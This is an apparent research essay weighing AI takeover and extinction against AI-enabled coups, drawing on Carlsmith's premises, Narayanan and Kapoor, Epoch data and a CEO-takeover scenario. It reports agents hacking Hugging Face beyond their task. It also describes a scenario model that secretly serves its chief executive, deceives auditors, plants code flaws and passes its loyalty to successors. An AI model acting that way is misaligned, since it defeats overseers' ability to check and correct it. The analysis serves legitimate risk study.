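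If nobody can win, every competitor has a selfish reason to stop, even without trusting the others' intentions. Soares proposes that the United States and China monitor advanced chips as if they were the uranium or plutonium in nuclear weapons. Training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips, so he thinks an agreement between the two countries would be enough to stop everyone else.

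A review of the book in Lawfare lists three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The last question matters most for the dispute with people who fear capture. The AI that Davidson and colleagues have in mind may arrive some time before full superintelligence. So even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right that nobody would control a superintelligence, a general might first use weaker, more obedient AI to take over his country. He would then keep power only as long as nobody, including him, built a stronger AI.

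In September 2026 similar warnings came from inside the companies. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Soares gave a higher figure in Business Today's *‘AI could end humanity in...’*, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said there is no chance. The researchers' statements are good evidence that they are sincere and that this fear is no longer confined to outsiders, but they add little to the argument itself, which people can examine without knowing who believes it.

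### Carlsmith's chain of premises

The book moves quickly from losing control to everyone's death. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, had divided a similar argument into six premises and given his own probability for each. He wrote before ChatGPT, so his numbers are now mostly of historical interest, but his premises separate questions that people often treat as one.

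His argument concerns "strategic AI", the table's term for AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make plans and carry them out. They also understand the world well enough to see what having power would let them do. Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true, so multiplying the probabilities gives the probability that every premise is true.

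| Premise, by 2070 | Carlsmith's probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build strategic AI | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build strategic AI that will not seek power in unintended ways than to build AI that will, but still looks attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of it does seek power in this way, causing more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
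| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith differs most from Yudkowsky and Soares on the third premise. He expected it to be very difficult to make an AI that would never seek power. But he thought developers might need only a system that behaved well in the situations it actually met, while people limited its abilities and monitored it. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that a superintelligence will meet situations that nobody has tested.

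He was also unsure that very serious damage would grow into permanent disempowerment. A trillion dollars in damage, roughly the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, would be terrible but would leave most of the world able to respond. Governments might ban some systems, and companies might recall others. Nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors, and people have largely refrained from cloning human beings even though there might be demand for it. OpenAI's pauses after the attack on Hugging Face were a small example of such a response.

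By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. His original estimate ranged from about 1 to about 40 per cent when he tried low and high values for the premises. If we take the first two premises for granted, perhaps because companies already sell AI agents that plan and act, multiplying his original probabilities for the other four gives 9.9 per cent. This is close to his revised estimate, but he did not say he had reached it this way.

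Some readers thought the method made the risk look too small. A comment on the forum post *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5 per cent risk implies 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will happen by 2070. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* objected that Carlsmith had asked what must go wrong for a catastrophe to happen, when he could have asked what must go right for people to become safe. If safety required six successes, each 90 per cent likely given the ones before it, the chance of achieving all six would be only 53 per cent. The same author might assign probabilities that seem reasonable to the steps in both lists without noticing that the totals conflict.

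Carlsmith knew about this problem. He restated the argument with three premises (65, 35 and 20 per cent) and again got about 5 per cent, although this is a weak check because he had tried to keep his answers consistent. He also said his estimate might be too high, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discussed AI with already worried about it.

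### The same premises for a coup

Carlsmith's estimate leaves out cases where AI gives power to the wrong people, so an AI-enabled coup, however terrible, would add nothing to his 5 per cent. But his chain of premises can be adapted to a coup with few changes.

| Question | AI takeover | AI-enabled coup |
|---|---|---|
| How capable is the AI? | Better than the best humans at tasks that bring power | Much the same |
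| Why does it have access to power? | Companies and states find it too useful to do without | An army, government or leading company relies on it in place of staff |
| What does it do there? | Pursues goals that nobody meant it to have | Obeys one person or a small group, openly or secretly |
| Whose decision starts the attempt? | The AI's | That of a person willing to give the order |
| Why does nobody stop it? | People fail to correct the problem in time | Courts, soldiers and rivals can no longer resist |
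| Who loses power? | Nearly all of humanity | Everyone outside the ruling group, at first in one country |

The first two rows are nearly identical, so evidence about them should make people more worried about both outcomes. Examples include faster progress in AI, which would also leave less time to notice mistakes, and the spread of AI through armies and governments. OpenAI's slowness to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack is also bad news on both views, because a company that cannot see what its agents are doing might miss an executive's private instructions as easily as a plan that no human had suggested.

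Evidence about whether AI obeys its operators affects the two risks differently. Suppose researchers found a training method that made AI systems follow instructions even in unfamiliar situations, and the probability of Carlsmith's third premise fell from 40 to 20 per cent. His total would halve, to about 2.6 per cent, but the method would also make AI much more useful to someone planning a coup. Evidence that AI often ignores its operators would raise his total and make a coup less likely, at least if would-be rulers noticed it and were deterred.

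The number of competitors also matters in both cases. Davidson and colleagues, who most fear a single project far ahead of the rest, would be somewhat reassured to see five companies stay close together. Carlsmith would be less reassured, because he expected the least responsible developers to deploy dangerous systems first and others to follow for fear of being left behind. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them is reckless. Yudkowsky and Soares would take little comfort from either a single leader or several close competitors, because they think even a single careful project would fail.

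Some evidence bears on only one of the two dangers. If a president began to defy the courts, a coup would become more likely, but that would not be evidence about the goals of AI systems. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents did something serious that nobody had ordered, which supports the fear that training produces unwanted behaviour. However, the L.A. Times describes them as having hacked the company to solve a problem, which falls well short of having lasting goals of their own. The incident therefore supports the early part of the extinction argument much better than the later part.

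A person can worry about both extinction and who controls AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of *AI 2027*, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that he expects AI takeover and extinction by default, because superintelligent AI could pursue its goals better without people. He also asks who would decide the values of an AI that humans did manage to control.

### Why writers count disempowerment with extinction

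Carlsmith's chain of argument ends with people permanently losing power to AI rather than with extinction, and some or all of them might still be alive. The "extinction doctrine" of Amadori and colleagues covers both extinction and permanent loss of power, so someone could belong to the extinction camp without expecting extinction.

Grouping extinction with disempowerment makes sense because both are permanent, and because people without any power could not protect themselves if the AI later decided to kill them. Carlsmith thinks disempowerment would very probably be an existential catastrophe even if people survived. He makes an exception for power that people give up deliberately and with full understanding. He argues that AI systems might one day deserve rights, and that sharing power with them might then be the right choice, but he does not want that choice forced on us.

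The two outcomes may also call for the same precautions. Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that people should act in much the same way whether they expect a takeover to kill 25 per cent of humanity or 90 per cent. This is reasonable advice for a developer deciding whether to risk a takeover, but it is less helpful for comparing a takeover with a human dictatorship, because the number of survivors could change which is worse.

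Counting the outcomes together also hides what people are claiming. Hubinger's number was for the death of all humans and Carlsmith's was for their loss of power, yet newspapers and readers can easily treat both as "the risk from AI". A parent who hears such a number probably wants to know whether her children will live, and she might separately want to know whether they could vote.

The combined category also makes it easy to overlook that humans could lose control without an AI gaining it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) observes that most discussion is about takeover by capable, misaligned systems. The paper argues that enough disruption from AI could make people lose control even if no AI ended up in charge. That would fit Kulveit's and Kasirzadeh's accounts much better than Yudkowsky and Soares's.

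### From lost control to everyone's death

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (October 2026), cited earlier for its definition of disempowerment, treats extinction as a separate claim that needs its own evidence. It divides a typical catastrophe into steps. An AI-related hazard has serious effects in the real world, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, and civilisation suffers a disaster. People then fail to preserve or rebuild what they need, and the result is permanent. Evidence for one step is not necessarily evidence for the next. If an AI broke into a power company, that would be some evidence about the first two steps, but very little about whether anyone would be alive ten years later.

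The last part of the sequence is the hardest to establish. People live on every continent and in very different conditions, and some can adapt to the loss of electricity, trade or government. Anyone who argues that extinction would follow has to explain why everyone would die, including people in remote places. The analysis does not rule this out or estimate its probability. It also gives reasons not to read too much into the gap between what AI can do and what people can control, because there is no agreed way to measure either, and existing safeguards might still be sufficient even if the gap grew.

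Carlsmith's chain avoids this burden because it stops at disempowerment. Yudkowsky and Soares cannot avoid it, since "everyone dies" is their title.

Critics have questioned whether greater intelligence would bring that much power. The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence is not a single quantity that rises from animals to people to all-powerful machines. Any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and it can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later versions will improve again, and that at some point they will surpass humans. He says his argument needs no stranger idea of intelligence than that. This is a good answer to the claim that "more intelligent" means nothing, but it doesn't address the need for experiments,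 which take time and equipment however clever the experimenter is. The same objection applies to Davidson and colleagues, whose plotters would also need AI to turn intelligence into weapons or political influence.

Other critics accept that an AI might be able to kill everyone but ask why it would. In the post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that even an AI indifferent to humanity would compete with people for the same resources, and that people would lose.

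Paul Christiano, whom the OpenAI Foundation has since appointed to its board, replied beneath the post that Soares should put numbers on this. He guessed that killing humans would increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion, or perhaps one in a trillion. Keeping Earth habitable for people might delay the AI's expansion by about a month. He still thought a takeover had about an even chance of killing billions of people, but he objected to treating that outcome as almost certain.

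If keeping humans alive would take so little of an AI's resources, even slight concern for people might be enough to save them. In *Resources for Chapter 5*, part of their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI would have no practical use for humans, who are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and that it is unlikely to care about them even a little. The disagreement is therefore about whether its concern would be exactly zero or just very small. If it were zero, even a gain of one part in a trillion would be a reason not to spare people. Today's chatbots often seem considerate, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is unclear how much of that consideration would remain in a far more capable system.

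A post on the forum LessWrong, *I think there's a fallacy in going from "slight caring" to "slight percentage of resources allocated"*, argues that a small amount of concern might not help anyway. An AI that carried out long plans would repeatedly have to choose whether to spare Earth, and at any point it might act on something it cared about more. If it had a 99 per cent chance of sparing Earth each time, Earth would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 such decisions and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 500. This assumes that the AI decides afresh every time, but a good planner might decide once and arrange matters so that the question never came up again. The post also makes what seems a stronger point, that an AI might care about Earth in some odd way and improve it by a standard that left no room for people.

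Greenblatt expects many people to die after a takeover but thinks literal extinction is unlikely. Levin, in *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, disagrees and expects either relatively few deaths or extinction, partly because people would fight back. Humans would have to lose all their power almost instantly to die passively while machines built factories around them. If they lost it more slowly, their resistance would give the AI a reason unrelated to resources to kill them.

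Carlsmith considered another outcome, in which humans could not defeat the AI, or would not accept the losses needed to defeat it, and agreed to share power. He doubted that this would last, because a system with long-term goals that had already gained power against people's wishes would probably keep trying to get more.

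## The view that control will stay dispersed

Capture, gradual disempowerment and AI takeover all require AI to shift power much further than earlier technologies did. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that it will. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and that people and organisations will stay in charge of it. If they are right, nobody could turn a better model into decisive power before others had time to respond.

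### Slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between new AI methods, the products people build with them, and the use of those products. Methods can improve suddenly, but building products and putting them to use takes time, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. The software company Epic, for example, sold hospitals a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

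Organisations also have to change before they benefit from a new technology. Electricity brought factories little extra productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. The gains came when owners rearranged their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

Institutions can use this time to adapt. After automated trading apparently contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, regulators introduced rules that halt trading when prices move too fast. Companies can also lose by being reckless. In self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo pulled ahead of Cruise, partly because Cruise lost its licence.

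Slow adoption is a good reason to expect that people will have time to notice gradual disempowerment. It would also delay a coup that depended on robot soldiers. But Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because much of it is secret and it has its own dynamics. Their essay therefore does little to rebut the coup scenarios that most worry Davidson and colleagues.

Slow adoption also does not protect anyone from attackers. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), noting that an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The same would be true of a small group that used exclusive access to AI to hack an army's systems.

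Their critics mostly accept that the effects have been gradual so far. The journalist Derek Thompson notes that even radiologists, whose jobs once looked vulnerable, have seen employment and wages rise, but he asks what happens if AI starts to improve itself. *AI is not normal technology* argues that AI's effects can be gradual at first even if AI is not a continuation of earlier technologies. The outline of Narayanan's July 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, makes a similar exception, describing his framework as correct "unless/until there’s a discontinuity".

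### Why intelligence might not bring power

Narayanan and Kapoor think AI should be compared with people who also use AI, not with unaided humans, as in many arguments about superintelligence. They focus on power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment, and people get most of theirs from tools. Modern humans are biologically much like their distant ancestors, but their tools let them alter the planet's climate. AI would be another such tool. On this view, a plotter with an excellent AI adviser would face judges, generals and rivals who had AI advisers of their own.

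Chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can hardly improve on its moves. Narayanan and Kapoor believe few important tasks are like this. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, where chance limits how well anyone can do, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Persuading someone to give a little money to charity would not count as acting against their interests, since people often do that willingly.

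Testable predictions are useful, but the one about persuasion may not be the right test for coups. According to Singh, soldiers join a coup when they come to believe it is winning. Someone who deceived them about that would make obedience seem to be in their interest, so he would not need to persuade them to act against their interest, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider very difficult.

They also expect controlling AI to make up a growing share of human work. People could limit what a system has access to, monitor it for unusual behaviour, make its actions reversible and have it stop automatically when something goes wrong. Much of this is ordinary engineering practice, and they expect companies to adopt it because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes. The attack on Hugging Face shows that this incentive does not always work in time.

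The argument for dispersal also depends on other people's AI being roughly as good as the plotter's, which Davidson and colleagues doubt. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that people and organisations will stay in control, but that could be true even if only a few of them had control. They favour decentralisation because they recognise that a company could become so powerful that its failure would endanger everyone.

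### Open models as a check on power

Supporters of open-weight models argue that these models address unequal access, because the developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable computers can run and modify the model. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, a set of scenarios for policymakers, lists preventing concentrated power among the benefits of these models.

The main reason is that the developer cannot take back an open model. It can cut off a customer who uses a model through its website, or change how that model behaves, but it cannot do either to a copy on the customer's own machines. A tax office could also run an open model without sending citizens' records to a foreign supplier.

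This check depends on someone continuing to publish good models. In one of the Centre's scenarios, investors tell the leading American open developer that it is giving up revenue, and it eventually closes its best models and publishes only older or smaller ones. Existing copies would keep working, but they would become a weaker check as closed models improved. The strength of the check also depends on how far behind the open models are to begin with.

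### How long leaders stay ahead

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that Epoch counted 17 changes in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026. The median leader stayed on top for about seven weeks.

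This is strong evidence that leads are short, but the number of changes can exaggerate how often one company overtakes another. In data from Epoch AI, each of the following models scored higher than the one before.

| Model | Company | Release | Score | Epoch's range of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 150.8 to 161.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 150.2 to 162.8 |
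| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 153.1 to 164.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 155.1 to 165.4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |

The lead passed from one company to another in only three of the table's five steps. In the other two, OpenAI improved on its own model. The ranges also overlap so much that some of the changes may not be real. That overlap makes it harder to know who was ahead in any given week, but it also makes it more plausible that nobody was far ahead.

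The lead was still changing hands in November. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken Google's and OpenAI's latest models on many tests, soon after Google's had set the standard. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon stayed slightly ahead on a test of business tasks. Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's index, gives Fable 5.2 a score of 174. On that figure, the best score would have risen about 15 points in the six and a half months since GPT-5.5 Pro, compared with about nine in the eight and a half months before that. Epoch's recalculations can change scores by a few points, so the jump may be smaller. The jump would count against dispersal only if rivals failed to catch up.

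Open models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. The average gap was eight points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models eight and a half months apart, so by that measure the lag looks longer than four months. By either measure, Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that the lag is months rather than years.

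Countries are less evenly matched than companies. Epoch AI found that every model that has led the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The lead therefore passes between companies that all answer to the same government, so competition between them does not help against a coup by a president.

### What the rankings leave out

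The rankings mostly compare models that outsiders can use, but developers use their own models for some time before releasing them. If a company used a model internally for three months before release, an open model four months behind the public version would be seven months behind what the company's staff could use. One company could also have a much better unreleased model even if the public models are close.

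The public may not get the full abilities of a released model either. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two share the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A plotter would care especially about cyber capabilities, and access to these is more unequal than a single overall score suggests.

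Computing power is another source of inequality, but a latecomer can evidently match an earlier leader with far less of it. Kimi K2.5, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148.2, slightly above Grok 4, which xAI had released the previous July. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took about 86 times as much computation as training Kimi K2.5, although it labels the figure for Grok speculative.

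However, a latecomer with an equally good model would still be less powerful than a company with more chips, which could run more copies. Hindustan Times reports that one Anthropic engineer asked Fable 5.2 to design an operating system. The model coordinated more than 1,000 agents, which worked around the clock for eight days and produced a system that could start up on a laptop.

Any paying customer can use Fable 5.2, but few could afford to use it on this scale. Anthropic charges $40 for every million tokens the model writes (a token is a word or part of a word). If 1,000 agents each wrote 50 tokens a second for eight days, they would produce about 34.6 billion tokens, which would cost nearly $1.4 million. The writing speed is an assumption, and the agents may not all have worked continuously. Still, a government or a large company could pay that much every week, unlike a local newspaper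 investigating them. The Centre for Future Generations warns that power may concentrate among those who control the supply of AI, including chip suppliers, data centre owners and model developers.

### Whether AI research will feed on itself

A seven-week lead is short at today's pace of progress, but it might not be if AI sped up AI research. In Davidson's example, three years of progress happen in four months, so a seven-week lead would equal 63 weeks of progress at the old pace.

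AI already writes code and helps with experiments at AI companies, and its share of the work is growing. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI development relies heavily on AI, but they expect its role to keep growing gradually, without a single moment when the process takes off. More research may also bring less progress than people hope. They cite a study in which Johan Chu and James Evans analysed more than a billion citations and found that new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers.

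In 2026 Cunningham and co-authors found that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Suppose, for example, that researchers make AI 10 per cent better, and the improved AI then helps them make a series of further gains, each half the size of the one before. The gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to 20 per cent, and then the process stops unless people contribute something new. If each gain were nine tenths of the one before, the total would be 100 per cent. If each gain were at least as large as the one before, the total would have no limit, and the acceleration would be self-sustaining.

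The finding is evidence that an intelligence explosion had not begun. It is weaker evidence that leads will stay short, because feedback can magnify an advantage without becoming self-sustaining. In the example, where each improvement leads to another nine-tenths as large, an initial 10 per cent improvement eventually grows to ten times its size. The feedback could also change in strength as models improve, and the company where it changed would probably know first.

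One possible obstacle is that AI still seems to learn poorly from experience. In July 2026 Epoch AI introduced a test in which models play a complex board game repeatedly, and found little evidence that they improved. Researchers learn much from failed experiments, so a system that cannot do this would have trouble replacing them. But a company might work around the weakness, for instance by training a new model on records of an old one's failures.

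### How speed and concentration combine

The Centre for Future Generations built its scenarios around two uncertainties. One is whether AI research will automate itself and advance rapidly or progress gradually. The other is whether one dominant actor or many competitors will develop advanced AI. Each of the five scenarios has two endings. They are stories rather than forecasts, but they help show which assumptions matter most. Three are most relevant to dispersed control.

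| Scenario | Speed of progress | Who develops AI | One ending | The other ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress stalls | Many developers, with good open models | AI becomes an ordinary, widely available tool | Criminals use copied models that nobody can withdraw |
| Big AI | Agents become very useful but still need people | Mainly five American companies | European and open models keep some competition alive | The companies are strong enough to threaten Europe |
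| Diplomacy | AI accelerates its own development | Rival developers, under international rules after an AI incident | Licensing makes AI safe, but a few firms dominate | Trust fails, and AI safety divides the great powers |

Plateau is the scenario closest to the world Narayanan and Kapoor expect. In its better ending, one last enormous training run disappoints and investors lose interest, but cheap models keep improving everyday life. People have time to adapt, and no company is far enough ahead to dominate. In the other ending, the same training run succeeds. Employees who change jobs take its secrets to competitors, and four months later an open developer has a model almost as good. This keeps control dispersed despite the rapid progress, but the world is no longer safe.

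Big AI shows that a few companies can gain enormous power without superintelligence or an intelligence explosion. The American government restricts open models in both of its endings. In the better one, Europe trains a competitive model, so customers can leave the American companies. In the other, the restrictions reach cloud providers abroad and Europe has no good substitute. American firms then suspend services in Europe during a dispute over regulation, and European governments struggle to keep essential systems running. The companies' power depends largely on whether customers have alternatives, as it did in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

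In *Diplomacy*, AI research speeds up and governments have to respond much faster. Even in its more hopeful ending, control does not become widely shared again, because the licences that keep AI safe also let a few firms dominate the market.

Events in 2026 have not followed any one of these stories. In Plateau, progress has already levelled off, but in reality the best scores on Epoch's index have kept rising. In Big AI, Chinese companies are more than a year behind by early 2027, well above the average gap Epoch has measured. So far progress has been fast and leads have been short. This favours dispersed control, but it also gives many people and groups access to powerful models.

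### Copies that nobody can recall

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can watch for misuse, block a customer or switch the model off. It can't do any of this with a copy that someone else runs. Someone with the weights and enough chips can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer has lost control of such a copy even if the model does exactly what its new owners ask. Those owners may be a criminal group, a foreign intelligence service or thousands of unconnected people.

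In the darker Plateau ending, the open developer sees the danger and tries to prevent it. It publishes its model with a new protection against retraining and holds back the software that turns the model into a reliable agent. Volunteers soon write their own version of the software, and within months a research group breaks the protection. Criminals then attack shops, transport networks and local governments. The developer cannot recall the copies, so it can only warn people to improve their security.

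Theft could have the same result even if every company kept its models closed. Outsiders have little reliable information about how well developers protect their weights, but there are signs of weak security. According to the newsletter *AI #165*, unauthorised users from an online forum gained access to Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted. A developer can end that kind of access once it finds out. Stolen weights would be much worse, because the thieves could keep using the model after the developer discovered the theft.

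AI may make such thefts easier by finding flaws in the software that developers rely on. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Some of the increase is good news, because Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos to find and repair flaws before its public release. But an attacker with a similar model could look for the flaws they missed.

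Researchers have also shown that a copied model could help an attack continue without relying on any company's servers. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark describes an experimental program that spreads between computers and runs open models on the machines it infects.

The risk from dangerous models depends on how many people hold them as well as on what those people intend. If each holder independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing mass harm in a given year (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would do so is about 0.05 per cent with five holders and 63 per cent with 10,000, even though nearly all of the 10,000 would do no harm. Competition between companies does nothing to prevent this and may increase the number of holders.

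Narayanan and Kapoor would try to reduce each holder's chance of success. In their 2026 essay they note that programs anyone can download have for years been far better than people at finding some kinds of software flaw. Defenders used them too, with the advantage of better access to their own systems. An attacker making a biological weapon would still need materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders and track dangerous materials whether or not AI is involved. If such defences cut each holder's chance to 1 in 100,000, the yearly risk from 10,000 holders would fall from 63 per cent to about 10 per cent.

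That would still be an intolerable risk, and someone has to build the defences. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the federal government has done little, and that schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies are poorly defended. If open models remain only a few months behind, those institutions will have about that long to prepare for each new capability.

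## Whether AI can be made loyal to one person without others knowing

Competition between AI companies protects people less if one company's model secretly serves that company's CEO. Customers, officials and even competitors might then rely on a system that was helping the CEO against their interests. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, an October 2025 scenario by Kastner and the AI Futures Project, follows such a CEO until he effectively rules the United States. It uses the same fictional company, OpenBrain, and the same fast timetable as the group's *AI 2027*.

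### Ruling from behind the presidency

By July 2027, OpenBrain has hundreds of thousands of AI programmers that are better than any human. Its chief executive founded the company to cure cancer and fix the climate, and he also likes being in control. He expects the government to realise soon how powerful his technology is. Officials might then nationalise the company, regulate it out of existence or misuse the AI for their own ends, and he is determined not to let them push him aside.

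In this scenario, OpenBrain's chief executive wants the company's future AI systems to be loyal to him, but he cannot ask his engineers for something so close to treason. In August he instead gives the order to an AI that he uses privately and that never refuses a request. OpenBrain's oversight fails, and nobody notices. The next model, Agent-4, appears to follow the company's model specification but actually serves him, though he has not yet decided what to do with it.

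Later that year, the president puts a committee of officials and company representatives in charge, and the chief executive loses his special access and becomes one of several voting members. Some of the other members consider seizing more power for themselves, but Agent-4 talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. It also builds its successor, Agent-5, and gives it the same loyalty.

In early 2028, OpenBrain's American rivals are three to six months behind. Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to combine the country's AI computing power in one project, officially to stay ahead of China. The rival chief executives are suspicious and get permission to test Agent-5 with their own AI systems, which are weaker and find nothing. When they keep objecting, officials attribute their objections to envy, which is partly true.

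Businesses, government offices and the armed forces then adopt Agent-5. The Pentagon is wary, so it asks only for simpler AI to run autonomous weapons, but it misses the flaws Agent-5 leaves in the code. Agent-5 advises almost every ambitious person in the country, but it gives the chief executive and his allies better advice and promotes flattering stories about him on social media. One of those allies wins the 2028 presidential election and makes the chief executive a special adviser.

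By now he could stage a coup, but he doesn't need one. He gradually replaces the president's other advisers with people loyal to him. Kastner compares him to a shogun, the military ruler who governed Japan while the emperor kept his title. Chinese diplomats settle matters with him before the two presidents meet to shake hands. Congress and the presidency survive. The public jokes about his power at first, then slowly comes to accept it as a fact.

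In the Project Prometheus story, Reeves needed robots around the White House, but in this scenario the decisive act takes place inside a company, within a few weeks, before most officials understand what the technology can do. Almost everything the public sees afterwards looks lawful, so a journalist who investigated his influence in 2029 would mostly find good speeches and a presidential appointment.

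### Goals that developers can set but nobody can check

Kastner assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they want it to have, that nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has, that one company is well ahead of the others, and that the head of that company wants power and takes it when he gets the chance.

The assumption about character is a matter of judgement, but people in the industry have worried about it for years. In an email that emerged in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, the OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever objected to a structure in which the recipient "could become a dictator if you chose to". The assumption of a commanding lead is more doubtful, since the lead among released models has usually lasted only weeks. The group's guesses at the chance of such a dictatorship range from 2 to 20 per cent, assuming AI itself does not take over.

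Kastner admits that the first two assumptions are in tension. If nobody can tell what goals an AI has, it is unclear how its developers could know they have given it the right ones. He thinks many people at frontier companies nonetheless believe something like both, while safety researchers tend to doubt the first.

The assumptions are most consistent if good tests exist but institutions fail to use them. The chief executive could run the tests privately and confirm that his plan had worked. But a competent government could run them too, which would make the plan much easier to stop. If no good test exists, he is safer from auditors but knows no more than they do about his AI's goals. Kastner's story is mostly the second case, since the rivals test Agent-5 and it deceives them.

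The plotter has one advantage over an auditor, because he knows whom the AI is supposed to be loyal to. He can check whether it favours him in situations he thinks to try, while an auditor has to consider many possible beneficiaries. However, neither can easily check what the AI would do once it no longer needed the plotter.

The first assumption does not yet hold, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* by Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. The paper quotes a leader at one frontier company as saying that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree". It also reports that tests are becoming less able to distinguish a misaligned model from an aligned one, so the second assumption looks closer to the truth.

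OpenBrain's lack of human oversight is also becoming more realistic. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that people review at most about one in a million records of its agents' activity. Automated monitors flag roughly 100,000 of these records a week, and people read about 50. People still make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model.

### Whether the ruler would control his AI

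An outside observer cannot tell whether an AI is loyal to a chief executive or is using him, because in both cases it flatters him, defeats his rivals and does what he asks. The cases differ only if the AI's goals eventually conflict with his, and by then he may be unable to resist it.

Someone who secretly tries to make an AI loyal to himself might not learn much from testing it. Suppose he is 70 per cent sure that it is loyal and sees a 30 per cent chance that it has other goals and is pretending. A loyal AI passes his tests 99 times in 100, and a skilled pretender passes 95 times in 100. If his AI passes, he should be about 71 per cent sure that it is loyal. If the tests caught half of all pretenders, a pass would make him about 82 per cent sure, but a government with tests that good might use them to catch him.

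AI Futures Project suggests that this uncertainty could deter an attempt. A chief executive is already rich and influential, and if he has misjudged his AI, he could lose everything, including his life. He would have to be unreasonably confident to take the risk.

But he might not see the risk clearly. In the story, he fears that the government will take his company anyway, so doing nothing also looks dangerous. He creates the loyalty first and leaves the hardest decision, whether to use it, for later. He also discusses the plan with his AI, and becomes more convinced the more they talk. He relies mainly on this AI for advice about whether to trust AI, though it is the system he should worry about most, because an AI with its own goals would have reason to encourage him.

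His plot would also remove much of what might protect people from such an AI. He would get around the company's oversight, then eliminate the rival projects that might one day have built an AI able to check his own. He would also give access to the army, the economy and the news to a system he cannot inspect.

Each new model makes the chief executive's position more uncertain. When Agent-4 makes Agent-5 loyal to him, it is really passing on its own goals, whatever those are. If Agent-4 had only been pretending to be loyal, Agent-5 would serve Agent-4's goals and keep up the pretence. Pistillo and colleagues describe the same process without a human plotter, a "misalignment cycle" in which a misaligned AI influences the training of its more capable successor, which inherits the misalignment.

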